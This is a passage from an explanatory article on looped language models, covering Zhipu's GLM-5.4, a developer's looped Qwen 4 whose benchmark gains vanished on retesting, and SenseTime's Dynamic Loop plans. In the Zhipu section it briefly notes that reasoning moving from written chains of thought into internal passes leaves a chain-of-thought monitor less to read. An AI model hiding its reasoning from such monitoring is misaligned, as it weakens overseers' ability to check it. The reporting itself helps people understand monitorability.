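| MMLU-Pro | Broad academic knowledge | 71.65 | 75.05 |
| IFBench | Following instructions | 50.20 | 53.47 |

The gains are larger in mathematics and science than in general knowledge, which fits the earlier finding that looping helps reasoning more than it helps a model store facts. AIME25 has only 30 problems, so a gain of 11 points equals three to four problems. But both AIME25 scores are consistent with an average over eight attempts per problem, and the GPQA scores with an average over five. Averaging removes much of the luck in individual answers, but not the luck in how each model's training turned out.

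Zhipu's trial comes closer to equal computation than SenseTime's experiment appears to. Training an ordinary model for 10 percent longer would rarely raise its mathematics score by more than half, so the loop probably accounts for much of the gain. Its share might be smaller if the added training used especially good material that the ordinary model never saw. The looped model also does more computation every time someone uses it. Like SenseTime, Zhipu did not publish a comparison with a deeper ordinary model.

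The looped model wrote 2 to about 15 percent fewer tokens, mostly because its chains of thought were shorter. Zhipu interprets this as a sign that some of the reasoning has moved from the text into the second pass. That would save users time but give a chain-of-thought monitor less to read. Maier points out that other effects of the extra training could also explain the figures.

The evidence for the full-size model is much weaker. Zhipu published no benchmark table for GLM-5.4 with its announcement. In its documentation, Zhipu says the model won 51.1 percent of comparisons with its predecessor, GLM-5.3, lost 23.1 percent and tied the rest, but doesn't describe the tasks or the judges. Zhipu also says the model tends towards "marathon thinking", long stretches of reflection and self-correction. In outside coding tests that Maier cites, it took about four times as long as a competitor at its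 highest reasoning setting. Shorter reasoning in the 30B trial therefore didn't guarantee that the full-size model would be fast.

Zhipu opened general access to GLM-5.4 for developers on 2 December, at the same price as the previous model, according to IT之家's *GLM-5.4 API 上线智谱开放平台，价格与上代模型一致* (2026). When it announced the model, Zhipu said it would release the weights after further safety work. With the weights, researchers could run the middle layers once instead of twice and see what changes. That test would show which tasks depend on the second pass, but it would exaggerate the loop's value because GLM-5.4's later layers were trained on the second pass's output.

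Another looped model appeared the same week. Willison (2026), in *GLM-5.4*, quotes Thinking Machines Lab, a US company, as saying its Inkling 2 Mini runs its middle layers three times and reaches the right answer with fewer tokens. So several companies have independently decided that extra passes are worth the extra computation, though they differ on how many to run.

### One developer's looped Qwen 4

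Jason Titus, a software developer, used much less training to loop Qwen4-35B-A3B, a mixture of experts that uses about 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters for each token. *Qwen 4 Is Looped!* (Titus, 2026) describes how he left Alibaba's weights unchanged, ran the middle 16 layers up to three times, and trained only small connecting parts that take up about 23 MB.

The first results, which he posted on 4 December, appeared to show large gains. With three passes, the model's score on a sample of LiveCodeBench V6 rose from 48.3 to 66.7 percent. Its average over eight sets of problems rose from 75.4 to 81.1, and its score did not fall on any of them.

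Other developers then repeated the tests, and the large gain disappeared. One ran 454 LiveCodeBench problems and got 71.7 percent with the loop and 70.9 percent without it. Titus published a correction on 7 December. The original gain on LiveCodeBench came from luck in a single run and from a limit on answer length. Without the loop, Qwen 4 had often reached the limit before it finished its reasoning, and the test counted those answers as wrong.

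For his new test, Titus retrained the connecting parts so that the extra passes had more influence. He gave each model a chance to finish its answer before the limit and ran the mathematics and coding problems three times. The looped model averaged 82.6 percent and the ordinary one 82.0, effectively a tie. On LiveCodeBench, the scores were 66.7 and 65.0.

One benefit survived on structured planning and bug repair, where the looped model reached the same high accuracy with a little over half as much written reasoning and finished about 9 percent sooner despite the extra passes. On hard mathematics and contest programming it saved no tokens on average, so it took about 1.8 times as long to reach the same score. One developer made these measurements on tasks he chose himself, and they need the same kind of outside checking that corrected the first set.

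Titus's result doesn't show that Loop-9B's second pass is useless. Judging by its description, SenseTime trained all of Loop-9B's weights for two passes, while Titus changed almost nothing inside Qwen 4. He concludes that making the model more capable overall would take much more training.

His mistake is still a useful warning about SenseTime's experiment, which also relies on LiveCodeBench V6. If looping makes a model write less, a limit on answer length will favour the looped versions even when they reason no better. SenseTime doesn't state the limit it used or how many answers reached it. The same problem could affect Zhipu's trial, where the looped model wrote shorter chains of thought. Both companies could help show whether this happened by publishing the share of unfinished answers for each version.

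### Larger models and a "Dynamic Loop"

SenseTime plans to use loops in larger models and to release updates more often. It also wants to test more than four loops, and calls this experiment only a starting point. Its results give weak support for going beyond four, since scores on two of the four tests had already got worse at four loops and the others improved by about a point after the second. Larger models may be more promising. Zhipu plans to increase both model size and the number of loops, according to 新智元.

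The other plan is an architecture SenseTime calls "Dynamic Loop", which would vary the number of passes with the difficulty of the task. If a model made one pass for 80 percent of its tokens and four for the other 20 percent, it would need about 11 billion multiplications per token on average, compared with 13.1 billion for Loop-9B's fixed two passes.

SenseTime bases the Dynamic Loop idea on its finding that different tasks did best with different loop counts. That finding is uncertain because the differences were small and there were no repeated runs. The experiment also used a separately trained version for each count, while a Dynamic Loop would need one set of weights that works well at every count. Huginn's developers achieved this by randomly varying the count during training.

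Choosing the loop count once for each task would avoid the missing keys and values that caused problems in earlier models whose tokens could stop early. But the model would have to judge a task's difficulty before starting, and a task that looks simple can turn out to be hard halfway through. Zhipu is also planning adaptive loop counts, but Maier describes its version as giving more passes to harder tokens. That version could respond to difficulties as they arise, but keys and values would again be missing unless the passes share a cache, as they largely do in GLM-5.4.
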